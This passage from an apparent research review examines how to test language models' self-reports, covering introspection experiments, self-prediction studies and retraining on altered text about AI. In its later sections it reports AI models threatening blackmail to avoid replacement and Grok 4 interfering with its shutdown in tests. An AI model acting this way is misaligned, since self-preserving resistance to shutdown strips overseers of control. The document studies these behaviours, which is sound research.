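A single model uses both crude and advanced mechanisms, so a result on one task may not apply to another. Sonnet 4.5 has a state for Spanish that it uses when naming an author but not when continuing a paragraph. Similarly, a customer-service model may rely on a concept of private information when someone asks it directly for an address, but not when it fills in a spreadsheet. The tester therefore has to repeat the control test on the spreadsheet task.

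## Testing the claim on what models say about themselves

A tester can check a sum or a translation against the right answer, but has no such answer to check against when a model writes "I felt uneasy about that request". The recombination claim also explains that sentence easily, because the training text is full of people describing their feelings and of stories about machines that have them.

### Why the wording proves little

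Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, notes that text in the training data shows models how to act as if they could introspect, whether or not they can. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the "gaming problem", in which signs of a mind lose their value as evidence because the training data contains so many of them. A dog's limp doesn't have this problem, because the dog hasn't learned from books how injured dogs behave.

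Post-training then changes what models say about themselves. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) tracked how Pythia and OLMo 2 described themselves across 66 pretraining checkpoints and, for OLMo 2, three stages of post-training. Training on example conversations made OLMo 2 speak as an AI by default. Preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better, then suppressed its other claims about itself. The final reports still varied with how the question was framed and showed no dependence on the model's state. A chatbot's denial that it has feelings is therefore weak evidence, about as weak as a claim to have them.

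Even a true self-description may be copied. A model can correctly call itself a Transformer just because its developers trained it to. Lindsey therefore requires that a self-report not only be accurate but also change if the internal state it describes changes. That influence must not pass through text the model has already written. The model should also represent the fact that it is in that state, not just have an impulse to say a related word. He doesn't test this last condition directly.

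### Can a model predict itself better than an outsider can?

Privileged access is a way of knowing your own states that other people don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the example of hunger, which you can usually notice without watching yourself eat. If a model has something similar, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model that learned from the same record.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this by fine-tuning models on up to 30,000 questions about their own behaviour. A typical question gave the model a prompt and asked what the second character of its response would be, which it had to answer without first writing the response. They then fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first and tested both on new kinds of prompt. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted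 Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. When GPT-4o was the target, it scored 49.4% and Llama scored 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so one model's greater general ability can't explain the advantage.

A second experiment changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training data included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

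Binder and colleagues present these results as a challenge to the view that models simply imitate their training text. The results are evidence against the models having copied their self-predictions from that text, but the researchers' proposed mechanism is compatible with word statistics. Asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", the model might internally arrive at "Fuji" and then report "u". An n-gram program could do the same by looking up the next word in its own table, and it would predict its own output better than any program with a different table. The experiment doesn't show how the model arrived at "Fuji".

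In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models about internal processes as well as outputs. In one task, a model had to predict how activation patching would change an answer. In another, it had to predict how removing a hint such as "Hint: B" would change an answer. The table gives the share of exactly correct predictions about Qwen3-8B.

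| Model making the prediction | Effect of patching | Effect of removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained for the task | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained for the task | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, without this training | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The last row is the most relevant to ordinary chatbots. Without special training, Qwen predicted that the hint would make a difference in only 8.6% of cases, although Li and colleagues had chosen the questions so that it made a difference in about half. A model's unprompted account of why it gave an answer may therefore sound plausible without being accurate.

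A closely related model seems to share this "privileged" access. The older Llama-3-8B described features inside Llama-3.1-8B as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself did. Li and colleagues think this is because the two models have similar activations.

For broader habits, a model's advantage in predicting itself often disappears. Binder and colleagues found that GPT-4o predicted whether Llama would give in to pressure from a user slightly better than Llama did (76.5% against 74.5%). In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), models trained on another model's record predicted its reactions to changed prompts as well as that model did. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models their own measured history and asked them to predict their behaviour. Their predictions correlated with what they did at 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same histories correlated at 0.28.

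In contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped predict its later behaviour more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. Self-reports can therefore contain extra information, but the mixed results give no reason to trust a model's description of its habits over a good record of its behaviour.

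### Planting a concept and asking about it

Self-prediction concerns what a model would do. To test what a model reports about its present state, Lindsey created a known state in Claude by adding a direction for a word such as "bread" to its activations. He told the model that researchers could inject thoughts and would do so on some trials, then asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

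The prompt was the same with and without an injection, so its wording can't explain a difference between the answers. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word, and then named the word correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, no released Claude model reported one. If the true false-alarm rate were 3%, 100 trials would pass without a false alarm less than 5% of the time.

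Adding "bread" to the activations makes the word "bread" more likely anyway, so it is easier to explain why the model names the concept than why it first says "yes". Lindsey tested whether injections simply made the model agree with everything, and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions. But when he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just two of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept. The model also added details that nobody can check, such as a thought feeling "overly intense".

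Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models. At the best layers, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 31.7%. Neither gave a false alarm, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. The models named the right concept at most 13.9% and 12.9% of the time, respectively. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Qwen also gave "apple" a probability of 97% when asked just to name a word, so it was probably giving a default answer. A model can therefore report an injection because of its internal state and, in the same sentence, describe the concept in a way that doesn't depend on that state.

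The detection result has problems too, because injections also led Qwen to say "yes" to unrelated questions. At one setting where it did well, it claimed in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said "yes" more often when asked about injections into itself, so a tendency to say "yes" explains only part of the result at that setting. At many other layers, Qwen reported injections into *another* model as often as into itself.

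Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, investigated where in training the ability arises. The base version of Gemma3-27B claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one, as we might expect if it were continuing a story about mind-reading. In OLMo, detection without false alarms appeared only after preference optimisation. Training on the preferred answers alone didn't produce it, but training on preference pairs about any single subject did to some extent. This makes it unlikely that the models had merely learned what introspective people say.

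Models could still pass Lindsey's test by detecting only that something is unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Two open-weight models that had passed Lindsey's test often reported injected thoughts in these trials. They couldn't tell the injections from the prompts even when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer. The researchers couldn't run their test on the Claude models Lindsey used.

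A disturbance to a model's activations may be easy to detect. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations for one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one they had altered. The base model was right 89.6% of the time at the most favourable setting, but a linear probe reached 99.1%. Even before training, with random weights, a probe found the sentence in 37.2% of trials, compared with 11.1% by chance. A strong disturbance leaves an obvious trace, so reporting it doesn't imply that a model can report its reasons or goals.

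A denial can also be wrong. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights usually denied an injection even though its middle layers showed signs of detecting it. Adding a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The surrounding text therefore strongly affects whether a model reports a state, even when the state also affects the report.

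### Changing the training text about AI

Training text can also influence what a model does. In simulated offices, several models have threatened to reveal an executive's affair to prevent their own replacement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites blackmail rates of 79% to 96% from one set of tests. To find out whether stories about AI contribute to such behaviour, a researcher has to change those stories in the training data and retrain the model.

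Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did this with four models of 6.9 billion weights each. They trained one on ordinary web text and one on the same text with most material about AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, including news articles and stories. In one model's documents AI systems behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two options in situations involving deception, power or its own survival. They wrote the artificial documents to match one set of questions and held back a second set. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before post-training.

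| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions kept back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected the choices. The added bad examples changed answers only to questions that resembled them, which is consistent with the models having learned a narrow template. The good examples also changed answers to other questions, so those models must have learned something broader, perhaps a general expectation of how an AI assistant behaves, or perhaps something shallower. Because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all the questions, a model might have learned to recognise how the approved option is usually worded.

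After the same post-training, and when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Even the model trained on bad examples did better than the ordinary one after post-training, although bad examples added late in pretraining had a lasting bad effect. So stories about dangerous AI don't always make AI more dangerous. The researchers trained each model only once, so they couldn't measure chance variation between runs. The models were also small and only chose between written options.

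The experiment, like emergent misalignment, supports the view that a disposition can come partly from training text, but it doesn't show where any particular commercial model's behaviour came from. Some of that behaviour involves actions as well as words. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that Grok 4 interfered with its shutdown procedure in about 90% of tests by the research group Palisade, even though it had been told that allowing shutdown took priority over everything else. As with a threat sent by email, the consequences are the same whether the model was following a story's plot or pursuing a goal.

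It may not be possible to tell from a behaviour alone where it came from. Palisade found that models resisted shutdown more when told that they would never run again. A model could have learned this from fiction about dying machines, but an aim that requires the model to keep running would have the same effect. To separate these explanations, a tester could present the model's permanent shutdown as a routine entry in a maintenance spreadsheet, then describe the shutdown of an unrelated program in the style of a thriller. Interference only in the thriller would suggest that the behaviour came from fiction, while interference only with the model's own shutdown, however dull the description, would suggest something more like an aim.

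### One self-report, test by test

Suppose an open-weight model writes, "I would rather not be shut down, and I notice some reluctance when you mention it." The first half implies something about what the model would choose, and the second half describes a present state. A tester with the model's training corpus and enough computing power could examine both.

The tester first asks the model the same question in a form, in a diary and in another language. Next, the tester collects the model's decisions in many situations where it can allow or delay a shutdown, and trains both that model and a second one to predict them. The tester then uses texts about people who don't want to do something to find a direction in the model's activations that represents reluctance, and strengthens or weakens it while the model answers. The model should answer with a code word, such as "blue" for reluctance and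 "green" for none, because steering by itself might make the word "reluctant" more likely. Finally, the tester retrains the model without text about AI and shutdown.

| Test | Result | What the tester may say |
|---|---|---|
| Different framing | The report reverses | The way of asking largely determines the report |
| Predicting choices | No better than always guessing the most common choice | The model's self-predictions are no guide to what it will do |
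| | Better than that, but no better than the second model | The model can describe its habits, but so can an outsider |
| | Better than the second model | The model uses information about itself that the record lacks |
| Altering the state | The code stays the same | Nothing links the report to this state |
| | The code changes, but injecting "bread" has the same effect | The report responds to disturbances in general |
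| | The code follows reluctance and no other injected concept | The report depends on this state, at least in this setting |
| Retraining | The report disappears, but the choices stay the same | The removed text supplied the words; the disposition has another source |
| | Both disappear | The removed text contributed to a disposition that the original model really has |
| | Both remain | The model didn't need this text for either |

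The comparisons need enough cases to distinguish a real difference from chance. In an invented example, the model allows the shutdown in 72% of 400 new situations. It predicts its own choice correctly in 78% of them, and the second model predicts the first model's choice correctly in 76%. Both beat the 72% from always guessing "allow", but the difference between them is smaller than its standard error of about 3 points. The tester can conclude that the model's choices are somewhat predictable, but has no evidence of privileged access.

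If the model passed every test, the tester could treat its report as a reading of an internal state that also affects its choices. This wouldn't show that the model feels reluctant. A fuel gauge accurately reports the level in the tank without feeling anything, and *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) likewise points out that a system may monitor itself accurately without having any experiences. Failing the tests wouldn't show that the model has no feelings, since newborn babies can't describe their own states and few people conclude that they feel nothing.
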